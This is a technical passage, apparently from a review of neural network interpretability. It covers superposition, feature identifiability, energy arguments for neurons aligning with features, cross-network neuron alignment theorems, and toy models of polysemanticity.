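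A linear decoder that explains little variance can still be useful. Suppose 1,000 neurons store 10,000 on-off features, about ten of which are on for any input. If the feature directions have typical overlaps of 0.03 with mixed signs, the interference in each reading is about 0.1. The reading is near 1 when a feature is on and near 0 when it is off, so a threshold of 0.5 would nearly always separate the two cases. Yet the best linear decoder explains only about 10% of the feature's variance, because a feature that is on for one input in a thousand has a variance of only 0.001, while the interference has a variance of about 0.01. Low explained variance from a linear decoder is therefore weak evidence that the layer does not store a feature.

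The shared dimension is also a case of superposition with perfect axis alignment. If that dimension is a neuron, both feature directions lie on its axis, pointing in opposite directions. ReLU would erase the negative side, but a neuron whose activation can be negative could store such a pair.

### Three features in a plane

Three directions at 120 degrees to one another have overlaps of −1/2, which meets the Welch bound. If only one feature is active, with strength t, the readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2. ReLU removes the two negative readings and leaves the correct one unchanged, so recovery is exact at every strength. This did not work for the pentagon, because some of its false readings were positive.

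If two features are active at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and ReLU turns these into 0.5, 0.5 and 0. This output has the right features active, but at half their strengths. A decoder that compares the three readings can recover the correct strengths by subtracting the lowest reading from all three, which gives 1.5, 1.5 and 0, and then dividing by 1.5. This works for any two nonnegative strengths as long as the third feature is absent.

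If all three features are active at equal strength, they cancel, as all five did in the pentagon, and no decoder can distinguish the result from an input with no features. More generally, adding the same amount to all three strengths never changes h. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this by using the three directions for red, green and blue. A dark red (one third red, no green or blue) has the same activation vector as a salmon pink (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue).

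### How many neurons a decoder needs

If overlaps up to a fixed size are allowed, the number of available directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, m. Garg and colleagues use a standard construction in which each entry of each direction is randomly +1/√m or −1/√m. The chance that two such directions overlap by more than μ is at most 2e^(−mμ²/2). For 1,000 neurons and μ = 0.2, this is about four in a billion, so more than 20,000 directions can exist with no two overlapping by more than 0.2. Doubling the number of neurons squares the guaranteed number of directions, to more than 400 million.

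But small overlaps add up when several features are active. If at most k features are active, each with a strength of at most 1, the interference is at most kμ. Keeping it below a tolerance ε requires μ to be about ε/k, and for a fixed ε the construction then needs on the order of k² log d neurons.

Garg and colleagues prove that a linear decoder cannot do much better, even with freely chosen readout vectors. It needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(d/k) neurons to keep the error below ε for every combination of k features. With fewer neurons, every sufficiently large group of features includes a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. It follows by a counting argument that some feature receives interference of this size from at least 2k others. At least k of those shift its reading in the same direction, so an input with k of them active makes the error exceed ε.

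Nonlinear decoders can work with fewer neurons. The classical result comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, and *Robust Uncertainty Principles* by Candès, Romberg and Tao (2006) contributed to it. The decoder looks for the set of feature strengths with the smallest total absolute value among all the sets that reproduce h. If the feature directions are suitable, on the order of k log(d/k) neurons are enough for exact recovery, so the number needed grows roughly in proportion to k rather than k².

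In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. With d = 34 million and k = 300, k² log d is about 1.6 million and k log(d/k) is about 3,500. Both expressions leave out constant factors, so neither is an actual number of neurons.

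The next layer of a network can't run the search that compressed sensing requires, because each of its neurons just takes a weighted sum, adds a constant and applies an activation function. Garg and colleagues show that for on-off features, the constant and any increasing activation function don't change how the lower bound scales. If an input without the feature gives a higher reading than an input with it, an increasing function can't reverse their ranking.

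This is consistent with the advantage of ReLU in the two-feature example, because that example measured average error on rare features, whereas Garg and colleagues require a correct answer for every combination of k features. Typical combinations are much easier than the worst ones. For on-off features that are active at random, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a ReLU decoder identifies the active features with high probability when their expected number is up to the order of m/log d. In the worst case, their guarantee covers only about √m. With overlaps of about 1/√m, the interference from k features is k/√m if it all has the same sign, but typically only about √(k/m) if the signs are mixed and partly cancel. A network that stores millions of features in a few thousand dimensions probably has to rely on this cancellation, so some unusual combinations of features could cause it to misread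 them.

### Each feature's share of the layer

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of a layer each feature occupies. The *capacity* of feature i is

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where the sum includes j = i. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Each of the two features on one axis has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, each of the three at 120 degrees has 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, and each in the pentagon has 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5. In all three arrangements the capacities add up to the number of dimensions, and Scherlis and colleagues prove that the total can never be larger. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, capacity also equals the squared correlation between a feature and the reading along its own direction, which is why it is 1/2 for the pair on one axis.

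Giving one feature more capacity therefore leaves less for the rest. In a small model that Scherlis and colleagues solved exactly, letting features share dimensions helps only if their kurtosis is above the Gaussian value of 3.

Rotation doesn't change a feature's capacity, so capacity can't show whether the neurons are monosemantic. But the way features in superposition share the space limits how interpretable the neurons could be, even on the best axes. Scherlis and colleagues show that when a layer uses all its capacity, its features fall into groups, and the directions in one group are at right angles to those in every other. Six features in three dimensions could form three opposite pairs, for example. Some set of axes would then give each neuron only two features, making the neurons nearly monosemantic. If all six features belong to a single group, neurons generally respond to many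 features whichever axes one chooses.

### Storing features and computing with them

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores, and this takes far more neurons than storage does. If only a few features are active at once, a layer can store d of them using on the order of log d neurons. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies networks that compute d outputs, each of which is on when two particular inputs are on, as in "French and mentions a dog". It proves that such a network needs at least on the order of √(d log d) neurons. Equivalently, m neurons can compute at most on the order of m²/log m such outputs.

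For a network that makes no errors, the proof is a counting argument. The same d outputs can appear in d! different orders, and each order is a separate task. The weights need at least log₂(d!) bits, or roughly d log d, to specify which task the network performs. A layer with m inputs and m neurons has m² weights, so if each weight has a fixed number of bits, m² must be at least of order d log d. For a million outputs, log₂(d!) is about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, a square layer would need about 1,500 neurons, whereas log₂ of a million is about 20.

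Adler and Shavit also construct a network with on the order of √d log d neurons, close to the lower bound. The bound applies to an architecture that can perform any task in the family given the right weights, but a single regular task can need fewer neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) presents a one-layer network that takes d features and computes the AND of every pair to within a small error. It has about d²/2 outputs, but its neuron count grows only as d^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors.

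Shi and colleagues explain one such construction. Each neuron sums a random subset of the inputs and subtracts 1, so it fires only when at least two of its inputs are on. The readout for a pair of inputs averages all the neurons that receive both. Other active inputs make some of these neurons fire too, but if few inputs are active, the averaging keeps the error small. Every neuron in this network is polysemantic by design. Shi and colleagues add that suitable random layers already make these pairs readable, so decoding such a feature does not show that training put it there or that the network uses it.

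The exponential growth applies to storing features, so it is a poor guide to how many features a transformer's MLP neurons compute. Still, m²/log m is far greater than m in a wide layer, which leaves plenty of room for each MLP neuron to help compute several features.

### Whether activations reveal the feature directions

The results so far assume the feature directions are known. A researcher studying a trained network sees only its activation vectors, and different feature directions might have produced the same vectors.

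Independent Gaussian features of equal variance make this problem unsolvable. For two such features with mean 0 and variance 1, stored at right angles, the probability density at the point (x, y) is proportional to e^(−(x² + y²)/2). This depends only on the distance from the origin, so the activations form a round cloud that rotation leaves unchanged. Features on the neuron axes and features at 45 degrees to them would give the same distribution, so no method could distinguish them, however much data it used. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, states the same result for any number of features. If the variances differ, the cloud is longer in some directions than in others, but its long and short axes reveal the feature directions only if one already knows that those directions are at right angles.

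With sparse features, by contrast, a rotation is detectable from the activations. If two features are each active on 1% of inputs, at varying strengths, almost every nonzero activation vector lies on one of two lines through the origin, one for each feature, and rotating the features rotates the lines. Rotations are also detectable when features are not sparse, as long as they are not Gaussian. For example, two independent features spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square, and the positions of its corners show how the square is rotated.

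Independent component analysis is a set of methods that use such patterns to separate mixed signals. It rests on a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich proved in the 1950s: if two different mixtures of independent variables are themselves independent, every variable that contributes to both is Gaussian. Mixtures of non-Gaussian features therefore cannot form a second set of independent features. Wang and Seigal (2024) explain in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* that when there are as many features as neurons and the feature directions are linearly independent, the activations determine these directions if and only if at most one feature is Gaussian. The order, sign and scale of the features are always arbitrary.

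Superposition makes the directions harder, but not impossible, to find. Wang and Seigal report that when there are more features than neurons and no feature is Gaussian, the activations determine the directions as long as no two lie on the same line. Three independent non-Gaussian features at 120 degrees meet this condition, but the pair stored as +1 and −1 does not, since its activations could equally come from one feature with three possible values. Even when the directions are known, a decoder may be unable to recover the features' strengths on a particular input, as when all three features at 120 degrees cancel.

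Extra assumptions can make even Gaussian features identifiable. In *On the Identifiability of Sparse ICA without Assuming Non-Gaussianity*, Ng, Zheng and colleagues (2024) identify them by restricting which hidden sources affect which observed variables. In a neural network, this would mean restricting which features affect which neurons. The assumption helps because a rotation usually destroys such a pattern. But it is also an assumption about how features relate to the neuron axes, so anyone using it to test for axis alignment would be assuming part of the answer.

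### What would make a set of features the true one

When a network has more features than neurons, its feature directions are not strictly a basis, though people sometimes speak of a network's "true feature basis". A basis for m dimensions has exactly m directions and gives every point only one set of coordinates. With an overcomplete set of directions, each point has infinitely many possible sets of coordinates, and choosing one requires a further condition, such as using as few features as possible.

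Independence is also a strong assumption for real features, since texts that mention dogs often mention pets. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) replace it with sparsity and variety. They assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most K features, that every combination of K features occurs at sufficiently varied strengths, and that the directions are distinct enough for the features to be recoverable. Any other dictionary that describes every vector exactly then needs at least K features on some inputs, and a smaller dictionary needs at least 2K on some inputs. Similarly, if trees always appeared beside pavements, one word could cover both, but describing a tree on its own would take more words.

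This gives a precise meaning to the claim that one set of features is the right one, but only under the theorem's assumptions. Peng and colleagues say that the theorem does not prove that such features exist, and that its strong conclusion could count as evidence against the assumptions. They do find some support in sparse autoencoders trained on two embedding models. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of about 4,000 features have matches in all the larger dictionaries.

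A unique solution is also not always meaningful. When independent Gaussian noise passes through ReLU, the resulting activations are independent and non-Gaussian, so they meet the conditions for a unique solution. With enough data, independent component analysis would correctly identify the neuron axes as the sources of the activations, even though the layer represents nothing.

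## Mathematical reasons for features to line up with neurons

ReLU can make the neuron axes stand out even in a layer that represents nothing. Still, there are two mathematical arguments that alignment can be more than a side effect of ReLU. The first is that when a layer's activity can't be negative and uses energy, the best arrangement is for each neuron to represent a single variable. The second is a theorem that, under certain conditions, two networks that carry the same information must also share their neuron axes.

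### The cheapest code for two variables

Suppose two neurons store two independent variables, x and y, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Activations can't be negative, and energy use is the average of the sum of their squares. In the aligned code, the activations are x and y. The averages of x² and y² are each 1/3, so the code uses 2/3.

Rotating this code by 45 degrees gives (x − y)/√2 and (x + y)/√2. The first can fall to −0.71, so the layer has to add an offset of 0.71 to keep it from going negative. A neuron's average squared activation is its variance plus the square of its mean. Each rotated neuron has a variance of 1/12 and a mean of 0.71, so its average squared activation is 1/12 + 1/2 = 7/12. The total for the pair is 7/6, compared with 2/3 before the rotation. The total variance is 1/6 in both codes, so the increase comes entirely from the higher means. For a rotation by any angle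 θ up to 90 degrees, the total average squared activation is 2/3 + ½ sin 2θ. Even a 5-degree rotation raises it from 0.67 to 0.75.

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, proved a general version. They consider any number of independent variables, each with mean 0, variance σ² and a range from −a to a. Neuron j's activation is a weighted sum of the variables, with weights Mⱼₖ, plus an offset. Independent variables sometimes all take their worst values at once, so the smallest safe offset is a times the sum of the absolute weights. If the neurons' total variance is fixed at C, the energy cost is

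(1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|.

The first term is the same for every code. The second is zero only if no neuron has more than one nonzero weight. In the example above, the first term is 2/3, and the second is 0 for the aligned code and 1/2 for the rotated one.

Fixing the variance stops the layer from reducing its energy by shrinking its activations, but the layer could still drop some of the variables. A second theorem rules this out by requiring the next layer to reconstruct the data exactly, using weights whose squares have a fixed sum. It assumes that the variables enter the data along perpendicular directions of equal length. The linear code with the lowest energy then stores every variable, and each neuron still stores only one.

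Energy alone would not single out the neuron axes, because rotating an activation vector doesn't change its length. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) explain in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that non-negativity breaks this symmetry. In simulations with six independent variables, Whittington and colleagues found that neurons in a one-layer linear network specialised only when training enforced non-negativity and penalised both activity and weights.

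A penalty on the sum of absolute activations, the usual way to encourage a sparse code, did not have this effect. For two variables spread evenly between −1 and 1, that sum averages 1 in the aligned code and 0.94 after a 45-degree rotation, so mixing the variables lowers the penalty. But the same penalty did separate the variables when they were six categories, only one of which was present at a time.

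### Which extreme values occur together

The argument holds under a weaker condition than independence. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, showed that the most efficient linear code depends mainly on the variables' joint range. A neuron that mixes x and y needs a large offset because both sometimes reach their worst values together. If they never do, mixing can be more efficient.

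Suppose the points (x, y) fill only a diamond whose corners are the midpoints of the unit square's sides. Then x can reach 0 only when y is 0.5. The two variables are still uncorrelated, but the aligned code has a total mean squared activity of 7/12, while the lowest total for a code at 45 degrees is 1/3. The total is lower at 45 degrees because the diamond is a smaller square standing on one corner, and rotating it lines its sides up with the neuron axes.

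The exact condition uses variables sⱼ with their means subtracted and their signs chosen so that each variable's minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. The cheapest code gives each neuron one variable if and only if every mixture w of two or more variables satisfies

(min w·s)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σⱼ (wⱼ min sⱼ)²,

where the angle brackets mean an average over the data. The first term is the squared offset of a neuron that mixes the variables, the second corrects for correlations, and the right-hand side is the total for separate neurons. In geometric terms, the smallest convex shape containing the data has to enclose a certain ellipse. For two uncorrelated variables with a range from −a to a, the ellipse is a circle of radius a, which fits inside the full square but not inside the diamond.

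The condition always holds if the data include every combination of extreme values, even if the variables are correlated. "French" and "dog" could often occur together and still get separate neurons, as long as some texts have each one alone and some have neither. But Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which removing one data point switched the best code from aligned to mixed. This sensitivity depends on requiring exact reconstruction; when they allowed some error, very rare points did not affect the best code.

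The same pattern appeared in small nonlinear networks. Dorrell and colleagues trained ReLU networks on images with a single lit pixel to report the pixel's region and its position within that region. With penalties on activity and weights, and when the two answers were independent, each hidden neuron specialised in one of them. Removing corner combinations from the data produced neurons that mixed the two answers, but removing the diagonal did not. Without the penalties, the neurons did not specialise even when the answers were independent.

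The theory also offers an explanation for two conflicting results in neuroscience. Grid cells are neurons in the rodent brain that fire when the animal is at regularly spaced locations. In one experiment, they still encoded only position after the animals learned where rewards were, and in another, their firing patterns warped towards the rewards. Dorrell and colleagues point out that every combination of position and reward was possible in the first experiment but not in the second. They trained recurrent networks on a simplified version of the task, and the networks' neurons mixed position and reward only when every room had fixed reward locations. This fits the theory, although the theory came after the grid cell recordings.

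### ReLU codes that need no offset

All of these theorems assume that activations are linear in the variables, apart from the offset. The published version of the second theorem by Whittington and colleagues left this assumption out, and their corrected version gives a counterexample with two variables between −1 and 1 and four neurons. One pair of neurons carries the positive and negative parts of (x + y)/√2, and the other pair carries those of (x − y)/√2. ReLU produces each of these activations without an offset. Every neuron mixes both variables, yet the mean squared activation, summed over the neurons, is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with the same total squared readout weight.

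No non-negative code with that readout weight uses less energy than this mixed one. But splitting x and y into positive and negative parts also uses 2/3, because rotation does not change x² + y². Once neurons can split a variable in this way, neither code uses less energy than the other. This is a serious limitation, because ReLU splits a variable at zero.

Sparse features have less to gain from such splitting. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, analyse the cheapest nonlinear code for one variable I. It uses neurons that rise with I and neurons that fall with I, unless the variable is zero often enough:

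probability that I = 0 > ⟨I⟩²/⟨I²⟩.

If a feature's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when it is present, it passes this threshold once it is absent from more than 3/7 of inputs (about 43%). Beyond that point, neurons that fire for the feature's absence would waste energy. For inputs that each belong to exactly one category, Whittington and colleagues prove a stronger result that doesn't assume linearity: in the code that uses the least energy, each neuron represents at most one category.

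*Convex Efficient Coding* also gives a condition under which non-negativity determines the neurons, without assuming anything about what they represent. Suppose a layer's activation vectors include (1, 0) and (0, 1). Any rotation then makes some activation negative, unless it only relabels the neurons. If the only vectors are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), however, they can rotate by up to 26 degrees either way and stay non-negative. The paper proves that when activations spread widely enough, every non-negative code with the same dot products between activation vectors has the same neurons, possibly in a different order. Those neurons may still respond to several features.

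Ordinary training also usually lacks the penalty on activity that the argument requires. It often includes weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, but rotating a linear code leaves the sum of its squared weights unchanged. In the proof by Dorrell and colleagues, the activity penalty distinguishes aligned codes from rotated ones.

### Economy when features outnumber neurons

The theorems for linear codes assume at least as many neurons as variables, so they don't cover superposition. In superposition, the energy cost still discourages some kinds of sharing, but the effect is small for sparse features.

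Suppose x and y are independent on-off features, each present on 1% of inputs. If each has its own neuron, the two neurons' mean squared activations add up to 0.02. A single neuron with activation x + y has a mean squared activation of 0.0202, only 1% more, because the extra arises only when both features are present. A neuron with activation 1 + x − y has a mean squared activation of about 1.02, because its offset keeps it active on nearly every input. For sparse features, the large increase from mixing therefore comes from the offset, which a code with only positive weights doesn't need.

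Such a code can hold far more features than neurons. Suppose we split 970 neurons into ten groups of 97 and number the neurons in each group from 0 to 96. Each pair of whole numbers a and b between 0 and 96 defines a feature, which uses one neuron from each group. In group g, it uses the neuron whose number is the remainder when ag + b is divided by 97. This makes 97² = 9,409 features with ten neurons each. Because 97 is prime, no two features share more than one neuron. If every weight is 1/√10, the directions have length 1 and overlap by at most 0.1.

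A single active feature in this layer uses exactly as much energy as it would on a neuron of its own, even though each neuron responds to 97 features. The economy argument is therefore a reason to expect codes in which few neurons are active at a time, but it gives little reason to expect monosemantic neurons when features are sparse and outnumber neurons.

### Why two networks must bend in the same places

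The second argument compares two networks, A and B, and involves neither energy nor features. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) give both networks the same inputs and compare each layer's weighted sums before the activation function. They call the networks *weakly aligned* at a layer if an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) turns A's weighted sums into B's for every input without merging any two points. A rotation is one such map. The networks are *strongly aligned* if the map pairs each neuron in A with a different neuron in B, and the paired weighted sums differ only by a scale factor.

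Suppose A's weighted sums are x and y, and B's are the same pair rotated by 45 degrees, so the networks are weakly aligned at this layer. After ReLU, A's activations bend along the lines x = 0 and y = 0, whereas B's bend along the two diagonals. The next layer's weights and any further affine map can stretch or tilt these activations, but they can't move a bend to another line. So if the next layer uses these activations, the networks can't be weakly aligned there. This is why weak alignment at two adjacent layers can force strong alignment at the earlier one.

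The theorem applies to *used* neurons. A neuron is used if its weighted sum crosses zero on the task's inputs and the next layer gives its activation some nonzero weight. A neuron's boundary is the set of points where its weighted sum is zero. The proof also requires that different neurons have distinct boundaries and that the activation vectors fill a small region around part of each boundary.

When an input crosses the boundary of a used neuron, the slopes of the next layer's weighted sums jump by an amount proportional to that neuron's outgoing weights. For example, if A's first neuron has outgoing weights of 2 and 1, two slopes jump by 2 and 1 as x rises through zero. An affine map that merges no points can't turn a nonzero jump into zero, so B's next layer must bend at the same place. Only a neuron in B with the same boundary can cause this bend. Two affine functions that are zero on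 the same boundary are multiples of each other, so the two neurons' weighted sums differ only in scale. If the scale factor is negative, one neuron switches on where the other switches off.

The difficulty of the task determines how many neurons the theorem covers. Let m be the number of neurons in A's layer, and let r be the smallest number of used neurons in that layer with which any network of the same architecture can match A's loss. Then

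fraction of A's neurons with a match in B ≥ r/m.

If a layer has 1,000 neurons and the task needs at least 600 of them, at least 60% of the neurons have a match. If the task needs only ten, only 1% are guaranteed to have one.

Yamins and Nayebi prove a similar theorem for softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. Each softplus neuron produces a ridge of curvature, and the proof separates the ridges by their widths and positions. Paired weighted sums must then be equal, with no rescaling allowed.

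### Approximate matches and earlier layers

Real networks are never exactly affine copies of each other, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version. They score each pair of neurons from the difference between their weighted sums after the best rescaling, with 1 for a perfect match. The fraction of A's neurons that have a partner with a score of at least θ is no smaller than

r/m − (‖W‖ω₁ + ω₂)²/(κ²m).

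Here ω₁ and ω₂ are the typical errors of the affine maps at the two layers, and ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which B's weights between those layers can stretch a vector. The constant κ depends on θ and on the set of networks being compared.

The proof that κ is positive is by contradiction. If networks could come arbitrarily close to weak alignment while their axes stayed mismatched, some sequence of them would converge to a pair with perfect weak alignment and mismatched axes, which the exact theorem rules out. This shows that a suitable κ exists but doesn't give its size. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated it for any standard architecture, so researchers can't yet use the bound to determine how small the errors have to be.

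So far we have assumed weak alignment at two adjacent layers. Yamins and Nayebi's *zippering* theorems assume it only at a single late layer and work backwards. They require each layer to be *minimal*, which roughly means that every neuron's contribution can be distinguished from the others'. Strong alignment then follows at the layer below, which is the starting point for the layer below that, and so on. There are exceptions, such as networks with extra layers that together do nothing, but among minimal networks these occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights.

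Errors can grow quickly on the way back. If the late layers differ by e, and an error can grow by a factor of Lₗ at each step, the guaranteed fraction of matched neurons is

1 − e² ∏Lₗ² / ((1 − θ)²m).

Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, the error is 0.01, the required score is 0.9, and errors can triple at each step. The theorem then guarantees matches for 41% of neurons five layers back. Six layers back, the formula gives a negative number, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any matches.

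In a transformer, the strong-alignment results apply to the MLP neurons but not to the coordinates of the residual stream, which has no elementwise nonlinearity to create bends. An affine map can relate two models' residual streams even when no individual coordinate in one corresponds to a coordinate in the other.

### Shared axes and interpretable features

How much the theorem guarantees for a trained network depends on r/m, which nobody has measured. Yamins and Nayebi expect it to be moderate or high in many networks. They point out that larger language models keep achieving lower loss, which suggests that the added capacity is useful. This evidence is indirect, since a wider layer could help training without every neuron being necessary afterwards. Tigges and colleagues found that a model can do without most of its neuron activations on any one input, but this doesn't determine the ratio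 either, because different inputs may need different neurons. Yamins and Nayebi suggest estimating the ratio by pruning neurons or retraining networks with narrower layers. They also leave open whether real networks are minimal, and whether training moves weights towards the exceptional cases.

The theorem may not apply to networks that compute in superposition. Two networks that compute the AND of every pair of features from different random subsets of the inputs can give nearly the same outputs without having any neurons in common. This is consistent with the theorem, because the outputs agree only approximately, and only on sparse on-off inputs that may not determine where each neuron bends. But it shows that a hard task alone doesn't force networks to have neurons in common.

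Even perfect strong alignment would not make the neurons interpretable. For example, two identical copies of a network are strongly aligned however polysemantic their neurons are. The theorem is about matching the boundaries at which neurons switch on, whatever combination of features sets those boundaries.

Shared axes would still be evidence against the simplest deflationary explanation, because noise passed through ReLU would not explain why a neuron in one network has a counterpart in another. If separately trained networks match neuron by neuron more closely than untrained networks with the same architecture do, the data, the task or the training must have helped determine those axes.

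## Toy networks with known features: when features come to share neurons

The theorems about economical codes describe the best arrangement of features, but training may not reach it. Researchers can check which arrangement training produces in toy networks, because they choose the features themselves and the networks are small enough to inspect every weight.

### Squeezing features through a narrow layer

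The standard toy model comes from Elhage and colleagues. Its input is a list of d feature strengths. Each feature is present with a probability p that the experimenters set, and then has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network stores these strengths as the vector h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, which has only m entries, where m is smaller than d. It then estimates the strengths by reading h along the same directions, adding a constant called the bias, and applying ReLU:

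estimate of fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·h + bᵢ).

Training adjusts the directions and biases to minimise the average of

Σᵢ Iᵢ (fᵢ − estimate of fᵢ)².

The experimenters also choose the importance Iᵢ, which stands in for how much a feature would help a real network with its task.

This first model applies no activation function to h, so the entries of h are not strictly neurons. The model can therefore show whether features overlap, but not whether they lie along particular axes.

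With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how sparse the features were. When every feature was present on every input, the trained network stored only the two most important features, in directions at right angles to each other. When each feature was present on 20% of inputs, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 10%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

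The decoder's ReLU can make it worthwhile to store more features than there are dimensions. When an input contains only one feature, the ReLU removes negative false readings, and a slightly negative bias removes small positive ones. Without the ReLU, every false reading adds to the loss, and storing more features than dimensions never reduces the total loss.

### Sharp transitions and regular shapes

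The smallest case is again two features in one dimension, now with strengths that vary. The network can drop one feature, or it can store the two as +1 and −1. When both are present, each estimate is off by the smaller of the two strengths, whose average square is 1/6. For equally important features, the total error is therefore p²/3. Dropping one feature and always guessing its average gives an error equal to that feature's variance, which is p/3 − p²/4. Sharing is better when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. If the second feature has only a tenth of the first one's importance, sharing is better when p is below 16%.

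As p passes the threshold, the best arrangement changes suddenly, and the second feature's direction jumps from length 0 to length 1. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with ice melting. They trained ten networks at each combination of sparsity and importance, and the boundaries broadly matched their calculations, which compared only a few candidate arrangements. Shi and colleagues point to a comment by Tom McGrath, who solved the version without biases exactly and found another regime. When both features are important and usually present, they can point the same way, so the network estimates each as the average of the two. For features that are always present, this gives a total error of 1/12, compared with 1/3 for dropping one of them.

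In larger networks, features formed regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and computed each feature's capacity. The capacities clustered at the values for opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons, as well as at 3/4 for four features arranged as a tetrahedron and 3/8 for eight features arranged as a twisted cube. Five features in three dimensions could each have had a capacity of 3/5, but they split into a triangle and an opposite pair at right angles to it.

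Changing the frequency of one feature in a pentagon stretched the shape at first. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement left it out and put the other four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, often got stuck in the worse of the two arrangements near this point.

Elhage and colleagues thought these shapes might be partly a quirk of their model, and later work supports their caution. The simplified loss that Scherlis and colleagues analysed favours one large group of features in cases where the ReLU model forms many small ones. Features share dimensions in both models, but the particular polygons do not appear in both.

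### Adding neurons

To give the narrow layer neurons, Elhage and colleagues applied ReLU to it too, so that h = ReLU(Σ fᵢwᵢ). This made the axes matter, and features lined up with them. In one experiment, the networks had to represent ten features of decreasing importance with five neurons. At each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss.

| Share of inputs on which each feature is present | Neurons with one feature | Remaining neurons |
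|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | none |
| 20% to 50% | 3 | 2 neurons share 3 features |
| 15% | 2 | 3 neurons share 5 features |
| 12% | 1 | 4 neurons share 6 features |
| 5% to 8% | 0 | 5 neurons share 8 features |
| 4% or less | 0 | 5 neurons share 10 features |

A simplified version of the second row shows how two neurons can hold three features. Let the weights of features A, B and C be (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). At strength 1, A produces the activations (1, 1), while ReLU turns B into (1, 0) and C into (0, 1). Reading along the same weights, with a bias of −1 for A, gives the right answer when only one feature is active at strength 1. But at strength 0.5, A gives a reading of zero, so this code is better for detecting A than for measuring its strength.

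In the last row, each feature uses a different pair of the five neurons, and the features cover all ten possible pairs. Each neuron helps represent four features, so all the neurons are polysemantic. But each feature uses only two of the five neurons, a pattern that most rotations would destroy. A layer can therefore have special neuron axes without any monosemantic neurons, and a basis-sensitive test that picks out the axes doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning.

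The alignment in the table comes from a task that the network would do better without its hidden ReLU, and this is the model's weakness. The network only has to copy its input, and ReLU interferes with that. When Elhage and colleagues gave the hidden neurons biases, training made the biases large enough to keep the neurons' sums positive, where ReLU has no effect.

### Computing with shared neurons

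A better test uses a task that needs the nonlinearity. Elhage and colleagues let each feature range from −1 to 1 and trained networks to output its absolute value. Two neurons can do this for one feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Forty neurons used this way can handle 20 features, but the task had 100, each less important than the one before.

When each feature was present on at least 30% of inputs, every neuron was monosemantic, meaning it represented one feature. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, meaning they represented more than one. At 3%, a small number represented many unimportant features while the rest remained monosemantic, and at 0.1% every neuron was highly polysemantic. Both kinds of neuron coexisted in one layer over a wide range of feature frequencies, and the monosemantic ones mostly represented the important features.

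Many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for others. The inputs that activated such a neuron most strongly would nearly all contain the main feature, so a researcher who looked only at those inputs would call the neuron monosemantic. The other features would show up at lower activations.

Elhage and colleagues also traced how some of the shared neurons worked. In one pattern, a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂) and sends half its activation to the first output and twice its activation to the second. If x₂ is −1 and x₁ is absent, the neuron's activation is ½, so it correctly contributes 1 to the second output and adds a harmless ¼ to the first. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is absent, its activation is 2, so the first output correctly receives 1, but the second receives 4 instead of 0. Another neuron, active when x₁ is positive, pushes the second output below zero, and the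 final ReLU sets it to zero. Neither neuron's role would be clear from the inputs that activate it, since the second neuron only cancels the first one's error.

### Sharing by accident

In these networks, features share neurons because there are fewer neurons than features. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, identified another cause of sharing that operates even when every feature could have its own neuron. They call the result *incidental polysemanticity*.

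Their preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes the mechanism. The model resembles Elhage and colleagues' first model, but it has at least as many neurons as features, no biases, and exactly one feature present in each training input. It also has a penalty of strength λ on the sum of the absolute activations. Because the hidden layer has no activation function, only this penalty distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions.

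Random starting weights spread each feature over all the neurons. Training then acts on each weight in two ways. The benefit of representing the feature raises the weight in proportion to its size, at a rate of (1 − |wᵢ|²) times the weight, while the penalty lowers it at the constant rate λ. A weight therefore grows only if it is larger than

λ/(1 − |wᵢ|²).

With λ = 0.01, this threshold is 0.1 when the direction's squared length is 0.9, and 0.5 when the squared length is 0.98. As the direction approaches full length, the threshold rises and the smaller weights shrink to zero until only one is left. Each feature usually ends up on the neuron where its weight was largest at the start.

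Two features have the same favourite neuron with probability 1/m. There are d(d − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of collisions is

d(d − 1)/(2m).

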